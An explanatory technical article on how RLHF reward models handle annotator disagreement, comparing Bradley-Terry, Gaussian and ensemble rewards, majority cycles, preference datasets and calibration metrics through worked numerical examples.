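# Modelling Diverse Human Preferences with One Reward Model or Several

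## What happens to annotators' disagreement when a reward model is trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but most people can look at two answers and say which they prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Finally, the language model, called the policy in this step, writes many responses, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

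The preference data consist of pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. When several annotators judge the same pair, they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples across two public datasets, and attributed most of it to taste or vague requests rather than mistakes. The reward model still gives each response a single number, and the outvoted annotator's judgment can be lost at several points between annotation and the finished policy.

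### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually built from a language model. In the standard construction that Lambert describes, developers add a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the final token into a single number. This number, written r(x, y), is the score of response y to prompt x.

To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

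P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.1 gives 0.75 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves every probability the same, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

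−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to bring down the average loss over the dataset. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss to train a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts. It rests on an assumption about people that matters for everything below. Bradley-Terry training treats each vote as a noisy reading of one underlying score, as though annotators were interchangeable instruments pointed at the same quantity.

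### One pair, judged three to one

Zhang and colleagues list a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response A works through a list of factors in 356 words, while response B takes 53 words and mostly leaves the choice to personal preference. Annotators disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Suppose three of four annotators preferred A, so that the preference frequency p, the share who prefer A, is 0.75. This vote count is hypothetical, and the calculations below follow from the formulas, not from an experiment.

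Most developers would store this pair as a majority label, with A chosen and B rejected. This changes the frequency from 0.75 to 1 and removes the dissenting vote before training begins, so the training file records the pair as if the annotators had been unanimous. With an even number of annotators, there may be no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between expert and crowd annotators, reports that the two experts on an item in one widely used dataset disagree 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention would decide such a two-person panel's label on about half the data.

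If the majority label prefers A to B, the loss is −log σ(d), where d is the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The loss keeps falling towards zero as d grows but never reaches it, so training on this pair alone would always push the two scores further apart. In practice, they stop moving apart because of the effect of other pairs and because training ends.

A soft label keeps the observed frequency of 0.75. The loss becomes

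−[0.75 log σ(d) + 0.25 log σ(−d)]

Its slope is σ(d) − 0.75, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.75, so at d = ln 3, or about 1.10. Now there is a best gap, and a model that goes past it pays for the dissenting vote it has ignored:

| Score gap d | Probability of A | Loss on the majority label | Loss on the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
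| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.26 |

Training on the four votes as four separate examples is equivalent, because their losses add up to four times the soft-label loss. Even a single vote per pair preserves the frequencies on average over many similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, draws one of four annotations at random for each training pair to imitate ordinary data collection. Our necklace pair would then have a three in four chance of being labelled A, so its expected loss equals the soft-label loss. But one vote is not enough to tell whether annotators disagreed about a particular pair.

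A single reward model can represent dissenting votes through the size of the gap between two responses' scores. Whether it does so in practice is less clear, because the same parameters produce all the scores, so the model can't set the gap for each pair separately. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, some on majority labels and others on all individual votes, and tested them on 500 held-out examples per dataset. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. In the same expert-and-crowd dataset, that probability averaged 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all votes on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it averaged 0.66 and 0.58. Training on all votes therefore made the model less confident even where annotators agreed.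 Zhang and colleagues also found that score gaps on contested pairs were similar to those on uncontested ones, even when the training data included all votes. This result covers only one model size and average gaps, but it is a reason not to assume that a model trained on soft labels will reflect disagreement in its scores.

Suppose, though, that training has worked perfectly and the gap is exactly ln 3. The policy comes next. Stiennon and colleagues had their policy maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from:

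R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the odds of A over B become e^(d/β).

With β = 1 and d = ln 3, those odds are 3 to 1, and the policy would reproduce the vote. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs, which makes the exponent twenty times larger and the odds 3^20 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The effect is smaller but still large when the preference is nearly even. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference, which the same β turns into 88%. Real training stops short of this optimum, and a policy can produce far more than two responses, so these figures are not forecasts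 of what a system will write. They do show that a policy can discard a minority preference that the reward model had recorded correctly.

As β shrinks towards zero, only the ordering of the scores matters. A reward model read this way is a deterministic reward. If A scores higher, the result counts as one full vote for A, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. The same model read through the sigmoid is a probabilistic reward, which converts the gap into a probability that an annotator prefers A, such as 0.75. Much of the disagreement over whether to use one reward model or several is about which reading is fair.

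### Several rewards instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) start from the ordering. They concede that policies do not strictly follow it, but treat it as a workable approximation when penalties are weak. Since one ordering can't express a three-to-one vote, they propose a weighted ensemble of reward models. The total weight of the members that rank one response above another should equal the share of people who prefer it, a property they call pairwise calibration. For the necklace pair, members with a total weight of 0.75 would rank A above B, and the rest would rank B above A. Each member then trains its own policy, so the annotator who wanted the short answer still has a policy that would give it.

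The proposal raises three questions. Does a weighted set of reward models reproduce preference frequencies better than a single model, even when the single model's output is read as a probability? How should one score the match when the "true" frequency for a pair is itself estimated from a handful of votes? And how can one measure whether the models in the set differ in a way that matters or only disagree on close calls?

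### Four datasets with more than one vote per pair

Answering any of these questions requires data in which several annotators judged the same pair and their separate votes were kept. Such data is uncommon because many developers regard disagreement as a defect and remove it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this removal in unusual detail. Three annotators rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed widely. The team then kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the ratings still differed too much. The dataset excludes roughly half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences may have reflected individual preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same line, also keeps only the three annotations that agree most.

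Halpern and colleagues found four usable datasets, and most of the later evidence comes from these datasets. The table gives Halpern and colleagues' figures, except in the last two columns. The coin-toss column is a calculation explained below.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Voters per comparison | Mean majority share | Majority share from coin tosses | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
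| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 69% | 3 or 4, in about two pairs |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | 62% | 8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 (probably about half that) | 3.5 | 74% | about 73% | 2 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | about 65% | varies, in about two pairs |

MultiPref is the dataset in which the experts disagree. According to *ResponseRank*, it contains 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 prompts, each judged by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Two pairs for the same prompt involve three or four different responses. Halpern and colleagues leave out tie judgments and use 9,413 comparisons.

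*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) contains no human votes. It collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten existing reward models score them. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so the 9,402 training prompts give 263,256 pairs. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users depict human behaviour faithfully. Because ten equally weighted reward models produced the preference frequencies, an ensemble of ten can reproduce them exactly, but nobody knows whether the same is true of frequencies that come from people.

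Halpern and colleagues' figure of 21,000 pairs for HelpSteer2 looks like a slip and is almost certainly the number of responses. Wang and colleagues report 21,362 annotated responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts, which makes one pair per prompt. Halpern and colleagues themselves list 11,000 prompts, too few to yield 21,000 pairs. The original release also contained only aggregated scores. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual ratings for about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including the contested samples that the first release had left out. An average of 3.5 voters fits that later release better than the filtered one.

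Stiennon and colleagues built the Reddit TL;DR dataset and usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues kept only the small part with at least two labels. Stiennon and colleagues had retained labelers who agreed with the researchers often enough and dismissed the lowest performers. This screening removed some disagreement from the dataset, which may partly explain why its majorities are the largest of the four datasets. Even so, two labelers agreed only 72% of the time in the training data.

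The majority shares are also hard to interpret because a few voters can produce a sizeable majority by chance. If four annotators chose between two responses at random, they would split 2–2 in 6 cases out of 16, 3–1 in 8 and 4–0 in 2, for an average majority share of 68.75%. The average would be 75% with three annotators and 62% with ten. Compared with these averages, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR show more agreement than chance would produce, HelpSteer2 shows about as much, and MultiPref shows less.

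That can't be an accurate description of the annotators. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both datasets allow ties, and including ties in the total without counting them for either response would lower the majority share. Ties may have been counted this way, because the fractions that Halpern and colleagues list for MultiPref include 0.25 but not 0, although they also write that they excluded ties. The 63% and the 74% are poor guides to how much people disagreed until someone recomputes them from the raw votes.

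## Which preference frequencies can one reward model reproduce, and which need several?

Suppose a developer knows every preference frequency exactly, with no error from small panels. On a single pair of responses, a deterministic reward can predict only 0 or 1, while a sigmoid of the score gap can give any frequency in between. The richer models differ only when people have compared at least three responses to the same prompt in a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A.

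The Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, is a hard case from voting theory. It arises, for example, when a third of the population ranks three responses A-B-C from best to worst, a third ranks them B-C-A, and a third ranks them C-A-B. The preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A then each have a frequency of 2/3. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

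We can calculate how close each model can get to these three frequencies. Each error below is the squared difference between the predicted and actual frequency, averaged over the three pairs.

### One score per response

A deterministic reward has to rank the three responses. The order A-B-C predicts 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A. The squared errors are 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9, which average 2/9, or about 0.22. No other order does better. Matching the majority on all three pairs would halve the error to 1/9, but no order can do that.

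A Bradley-Terry reward has more room. The log-odds of a preference, ln[p / (1 − p)], equal the gap between the two scores, and gaps add up along a chain:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C)

The model's odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model has to predict 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%, so fitting two of the frequencies fixes the third. In the cycle, odds of 2 to 1 on two pairs would imply 4 to 1 for A over C, but the true odds are 1 to 2. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair, with a squared error of (1/6)² = 1/36, or about 0.028.

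That error is an eighth of the deterministic error. So even in an example designed to expose the limits of a single reward model, most of the improvement comes from interpreting one model's scores as probabilities, without training a second model. The prediction still describes these people poorly, because people who chose by tossing coins would produce the same frequencies.

The equal scores are an instance of a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the pooled choices of people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of people who prefer it to another response. The reason lies in the slope of the soft-label loss. At the minimum, where the slope is zero, every response a satisfies

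Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

with both sums running over the other responses b. Each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the fitted scores depend only on those totals. In the cycle, every response has a frequency of 2/3 against one rival and 1/3 against the other, and the totals are the same.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function that can give any response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a unique solution. Real training meets these conditions only loosely, but the direction of the effect still matters because pooling can overturn a majority even when there is no cycle. If three of five people rank three responses A-B-C and the other two rank them B-C-A, then 60% prefer A to both B and C, and everybody prefers B to C. A's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.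 B therefore gets the top score, and solving the equations above gives a predicted preference for B over A of 58%, when the true figure is 40%. A would have scored higher than B if the developers had never sampled C.

This outcome is defensible, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of two people in five. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about what comparisons leave out. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need it. The comparisons record which answer each person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the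 ordering by average benefit from such data. An ensemble could give the low-income students their share of the weight, but the data would still not show how much was at stake for them.

### A mean and a variance per response

A Gaussian reward model gives each response two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. A response's value to a randomly chosen person is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the person prefers the response with the higher draw:

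P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A larger gap between the means moves the probability away from 1/2, and a larger spread moves it back toward 1/2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement about a pair only by shrinking the gap. A Gaussian reward can instead represent it by widening the spread while keeping the gap.

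The extra number helps fit frequencies seen in people's actual choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on snack choices. KitKat won 84% of the choices against M&M's, and M&M's won 58% against Fruit Snacks, but KitKat won only 61% against Fruit Snacks. These preferences contain no cycle, but Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce them exactly. Multiplying the odds from the first two comparisons would give KitKat 88% in the third, and even the best-fitting scores leave an error of about 0.011. A Gaussian reward can fit all three numbers by giving Fruit Snacks a large spread and the two chocolates small ones. This makes sense if some people nearly always want fruit and others nearly always want chocolate.

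Suppose majorities prefer A to B and B to C. A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce these preference frequencies only if the frequency of A over C is at least as high as the higher of the two. Economists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity, and it holds for any model in which a single scale of values determines every choice. A Gaussian reward requires only moderate stochastic transitivity, meaning that the frequency of A over C must be above the lower of the two, unless all three are equal. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), the economists He and Natenzon proved that this condition describes exactly those models that divide a gap in value by a distance between the options. The square root in Thurstone's formula acts as such a distance.

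Neither model can produce a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean or score always has the majority. On the example, the Gaussian model can still get closer than Bradley-Terry. If A and B have standard deviations of 1 and means 0.61 apart, the model predicts the correct 2/3 for that pair. If C's mean is midway between theirs, the predictions for both comparisons with C approach 1/2 as C's standard deviation grows. The squared errors then approach 0, 1/36 and 1/36, for an average of 1/54, or about 0.019, which the model can approach but never reach.

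Giving A or B the enormous spread instead of C would work just as well, because nothing in the population distinguishes C from the other two. A developer therefore couldn't use a large fitted variance here to identify which response divides people. Fang and colleagues identify a further ambiguity that affects every Gaussian reward. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves each probability unchanged, so pairwise choices can't determine the scale of the variance. To address this, they collect two coarse labels for individual responses, recording whether each one clears a low and a high quality threshold.

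Even so, the variance can reflect real conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained Gaussian rewards on a dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Differences between the responses' means accounted for 89% of the total variation in value for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together. This share doesn't depend on the scale, so the ambiguity Fang and colleagues describe doesn't undermine the comparison.

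### Several orderings, and a limit on those too

An ensemble of three deterministic rewards, one for each group's ranking and each with a weight of 1/3, gives 2/3 on every pair in the example, so its error is zero.

But an ensemble can't produce every set of frequencies. Take the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking of the three responses agrees with at least one of them and at most two, because agreeing with all three would mean ranking in a circle. A weighted average of rankings has to stay within the same bounds:

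1 ≤ p(A over B) + p(B over C) + p(C over A) ≤ 2

The frequencies in the 2/3 cycle add up to exactly 2, the maximum for an ensemble, so no ensemble can represent a stronger symmetrical cycle. At 0.7 on each pair the total would be 2.1, which no number of components or choice of weights can produce. The closest ensemble fit is 2/3 on each pair, with an error of 1/900 (about 0.001), compared with 0.04 for the best Bradley-Terry fit.

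Frequencies of 0.7 round the cycle can't appear in data if everyone has a consistent ranking and judges all three pairs. In practice, frequencies this high could appear because different people may judge different pairs, or because people may contradict themselves. For example, if a different group of four annotators judged each pair, every group could split 3–1 in the direction of the cycle. The observed frequencies would then be 0.75 each and add up to 2.25, even though each of the twelve people had a consistent ranking.

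Si gives a case without a cycle that ensembles can't reproduce either. Suppose 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. If everyone has a ranking, at least 80% must hold both of the first two preferences and therefore prefer A to C. Si suggests instead that people agree about the order but find A and C hard to compare, perhaps because the two differ in many respects at once. A reward component that casts a whole vote on every pair can't represent people's hesitation about one particular pair. A Gaussian reward fails too, because it would require at least 90% to prefer A to C.

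The set of all frequencies that mixtures of rankings can produce is called the linear ordering polytope. Psychologists use it to test whether people's choices are consistent with rankings (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*). For up to five responses, frequencies belong to the polytope exactly when each lies between 0 and 1 and every set of three responses satisfies the bounds above. With six responses, new kinds of constraint appear. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) gives 40 inequalities for five responses, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight, the number of responses per prompt in PersonalLLM. Halpern and colleagues use the same polytope to prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known frequencies.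 This means no algorithm can do it efficiently for every set of frequencies unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

With enough components, an ensemble can reproduce anything that a Bradley-Terry or Gaussian reward can. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show why in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their model, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's common value and always picks the response with the higher total. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the population's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the choices follow Thurstone's formula. In both cases, the single reward summarizes a large population of rankings.

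The three frequencies define a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the part of the cube that each model can reproduce, calculated from the constraints above, as a measure of the model's flexibility.

| Model | Constraint on three responses | Error on the 2/3 cycle | Part of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reward | Each frequency is 0 or 1, with no cycle | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | Six points |
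| Bradley-Terry reward | Log-odds add up along a chain | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 | A surface with no volume |
| Gaussian reward | If majorities prefer A to B and B to C, A over C is above the lower of those two frequencies | Approaches 1/54 ≈ 0.019 | 1/2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic rewards | The three frequencies round the loop add up to between 1 and 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

By this measure, giving a single reward model a variance for each response brings it three quarters of the way to an ensemble. People's preference frequencies won't be spread evenly over the cube, so the volumes are a poor guide to how well either model would fit a real dataset. A better fit also wouldn't show that the components correspond to actual groups of people, since many mixtures can produce the same frequencies.

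### Do majorities often cycle?

How much these results matter depends partly on how common cycles are. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the reward rank the majority's choice higher in every pair, which is a weaker requirement than matching frequencies. Without ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

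They then consider at least three labelers, each of whom draws a complete ranking of n responses at random. The probability of at least one majority cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues prove this under two alternative assumptions. One makes every ranking equally likely. The other, which they call the Luce model, gives each response a positive weight λ and builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. The weights have to stay within fixed limits as n grows, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers. Because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, it gives no usable probability for four or eight responses. For three, Liu and colleagues ran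 a simulation in which about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings produced a cycle.

They take the theorem as evidence that reward models can't capture human preferences. But under either of their assumptions about the wider population, one Bradley-Terry reward would match its preference frequencies exactly. Under the Luce model, the chance that a labeler ranks response i above response j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with ln λ as the score. If all rankings are equally likely, every such chance is 1/2, and equal scores reproduce it. The cycles come from drawing a fixed panel of labelers from that population and counting their majorities over more and more responses. They are real if the panel is everyone whose preferences matter, but sampling noise if it is only a sample.

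A cycle can also be too weak to matter for calibration. One of Liu and colleagues' examples contains a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. No reward can order all three pairs as the majorities do, yet a model that predicts 1/2 for each pair has an error of only 0.0006. Conversely, Bradley-Terry clearly misfits the snack data, which contain no cycle. Counting cycles is therefore a poor way to judge whether preference frequencies need several rewards, because it measures a problem with ordering rather than calibration. Similarly, the impossibility theorem behind MaxMin-RLHF, a method that learns rewards for several groups, concerns how badly a single reward can serve a minority.

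Real disagreement also has more structure than independent random rankings. If annotators differ only in their ideal answer length, and each prefers answers closer to that ideal, a standard result in voting theory rules out majority cycles. Cycles can still occur when annotators disagree about length, tone and caution at once.

Liu and colleagues recommend modelling the preference between two responses directly, without scoring each response first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one such model, which takes both responses and returns a score that changes sign when they swap places. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also builds on this approach, because a single score per response rules out cycles. A model of pairs could represent even the 0.7 cycle that no ensemble can reproduce. However, it gives no response a score of its own for a policy to maximise, so developers have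 to train the policy another way, for example by pitting two policies against each other and rewarding the one whose responses people prefer.

### When each prompt has only one pair

None of these constraints applies when a prompt has only two responses. If one response is preferred with frequency p, a score gap of ln[p / (1 − p)] reproduces that frequency, and the prompt has no other comparisons that could conflict with it. A unanimous pair would need an infinite gap, but a large one comes close. A probabilistic reward that can set the gap separately for each prompt can therefore match every frequency in a dataset of such pairs.

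In preference data for reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. HelpSteer2, for example, has two responses per prompt, which are compared only with each other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot leaderboards, where people compare the same systems repeatedly. One leaderboard collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

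A second pair of responses doesn't change much. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the model can fit the reward gap for each pair separately, and there are no votes comparing A with C for it to get wrong. It can also fit two pairs that have no response in common. Preference frequencies can conflict only when the pairs form a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, which takes at least three pairs. MultiPref and the Reddit TL;DR subset have about two pairs per prompt, so most of their prompts can't contain a loop.

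An ensemble may still predict these datasets better than a single probabilistic reward. Real networks share parameters across prompts and, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, don't set each gap independently. If three prompts were near-paraphrases, a network might also treat their separate pairs as one loop. An advantage for the ensemble would then be evidence about training and generalisation, but it would not show that one reward can't reproduce people's preferences.

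Beating a deterministic reward would be even weaker evidence. The necklace pair has a preference frequency of 0.75, so a deterministic reward has an error of at least 0.0625 on it however it is trained, and any reasonable probabilistic prediction does better.

PersonalLLM is the exception, because a single reward could fail there by being unable to represent the preference frequencies. For each prompt, a Bradley-Terry reward has only seven independent score gaps to fit 28 pairs. But the votes are simulated, so such a failure would not show whether human preferences have the same structure.

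## How is the match between predicted and observed preference frequencies measured?

We could compare each model's predictions with the exact preference frequencies in the Condorcet cycle because those frequencies were invented. A developer with real data has only a few votes on each pair and must choose between scoring rules that can rank the same models differently.

Halpern and colleagues define their target for the whole population that annotators come from. For a prompt x and responses A and B, let p be the share of that population who prefer A. An ensemble of k reward components, with weights α₁ to α_k that sum to one, predicts

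q = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B)]

where the bracket equals 1 if component j scores A higher and 0 if it doesn't. The calibration error is the average of (q − p)² over prompts and over pairs of responses that the starting model writes for them. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if this average is at most ε, and perfectly calibrated if it is zero. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points. They chose squared error because it simplifies the proofs, and say that absolute error or cross-entropy could also serve. The same average can score a probabilistic reward, with the sigmoid of its score gap as q.

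### Calibrated on average, wrong on every pair

In most of machine learning, "calibration" means something weaker. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. For preferences, researchers gather all the pairs for which a model predicts about 0.7 and check whether 70% of the votes on them went to A. This is called binned calibration because it sorts predictions into bins.

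*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that matches the preference frequency on every pair is also calibrated in this sense. But a calibrated model doesn't necessarily match the frequency on every pair. Suppose people are unanimous about every pair, the dataset lists the two responses in random order, and a model always predicts 1/2. Half of all votes then go to the response listed first, so the model's only bin is perfectly calibrated. Yet its calibration error is 0.25, the highest possible for a constant prediction of 1/2.

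Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of binned calibration, can also penalize accurate predictions when people disagree. It takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. An option normally counts as correct if it matches the majority label. A model that predicts exactly 0.75 for the majority's choice on pairs with 3–1 votes therefore has 75% confidence but 100% accuracy, which gives an ECE of 0.25. To lower its ECE, it would have to overstate the size of the majority.

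Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using the ChaosNLI dataset (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). For each item, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Baan and colleagues scored an oracle that reported the 100 people's vote shares. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the task. They then made RoBERTa less confident with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, it made fewer badly wrong predictions but also fewer exactly right ones.

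The choice of measure also changes which method ranks first at comparing two responses. Li and colleagues trained language models to state the probability that people would prefer one response, and tested them on 1,000 prompts. Each prompt had ten votes, which came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. A version of Gemma 2 trained with reinforcement learning had the lowest mean squared error, 0.076, and an ECE of 0.088. The untrained model with temperature scaling came second on squared error, at 0.084, but first on ECE, at 0.083.

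A decomposition of squared error shows what binned calibration leaves out. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, adapts it to vote shares:

squared error = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the average prediction and the average vote share in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' average vote shares differ from the overall average, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the variance of the vote shares, which does not depend on the model. A model that always predicts 1/2 has perfect reliability but no resolution.

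### Whole votes and probabilities

Halpern and colleagues classify four common criteria by whether the label is the majority's choice or the observed preference frequency, and by whether the prediction is a whole vote or a probability. The last column applies each criterion to a pair for which three of four people prefer A.

| Criterion | Label | Prediction | Best prediction on a 3–1 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
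| Accuracy | Majority label | Whole vote | A |
| Cross-entropy | Majority label | Probability | 100% for A |
| Regret | Soft label | Whole vote | A |
| Brier score | Soft label | Probability | 75% for A |

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model picks the majority's choice, so a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous one. If most people prefer A to B, an ensemble that gives A a weight of 0.51 is as accurate on that pair as one that gives it 0.75. Halpern and colleagues therefore call accuracy "not meaningful" for their purpose, though much of the other work on diverse preferences reports it.

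Regret is the share of people who disagree with the model's choice, minus the share who would disagree with the most popular option. If the model picks B on the 3–1 pair, three quarters of people disagree, whereas only one quarter would have disagreed with A, so its regret is 0.5. Picking the option nobody prefers on a unanimous pair gives a regret of 1, while either choice on an even pair gives 0. Regret is therefore a fairer test of a deterministic reward than accuracy, but a model that always picks the majority's choice has zero regret however divided people are.

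Of the four measures, only the Brier score is best when the prediction equals the preference frequency. It is the calibration error computed from observed votes. Cross-entropy has the same property once soft labels replace majority labels, which is why the soft-label loss worked for training. Its serious drawback as a score for ensembles is that it can be infinite. On a 3–1 pair, the dissenting vote adds −0.25 log(1 − q) to the loss, which grows without limit as q approaches 1. A deterministic reward therefore has infinite loss on any pair where an annotator disagrees with its choice, and so does an ensemble if all its components make the choice that the annotator rejects. One such pair makes the average loss over the whole dataset infinite.

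Researchers can avoid this by clipping predictions to keep them at least a small distance from 0 and 1. Li and colleagues clip at 0.001 when they use log loss as a training reward. At that setting, a prediction of A with certainty has a log loss of about 1.73 on the 3–1 pair, compared with about 1.16 when clipping at 0.01. A deterministic reward's log loss therefore depends mostly on the chosen clipping threshold.

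### Other distances between vote shares

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is soft-label cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could have taken, so it is zero when the prediction is exact:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence ranks models exactly as soft-label cross-entropy does, and both become infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a choice that somebody made. Nie and colleagues prefer the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average and stays between 0 and 1.

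Swapping p and q gives the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p). Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reject it because they believe it favours a model that puts all its probability on the majority's choice. They are mistaken, because on the 3–1 pair the reverse divergence is zero for a prediction of 0.75, the true share, and log(1/0.75), or 0.29, for a prediction of 1. This measure pushes a model towards the majority's choice only if something prevents the model from expressing the true shares. A deterministic reward model has this limitation, but the reverse divergence would at least give it a finite score on a split vote.

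Absolute error is |q − p|. With two options it equals the total variation distance, which Baan and colleagues recommend. It is easy to interpret, since an error of 0.1 means the prediction is ten percentage points off. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement whose organisers replaced cross-entropy with distances of this kind because cross-entropy had behaved counterintuitively.

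Published values aren't always on the same scale. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) and Kohli's paper both sum the squared errors over all options. With two options, this counts each error twice, so their soft Brier score of 0.08 equals a calibration error of 0.04 as defined here.

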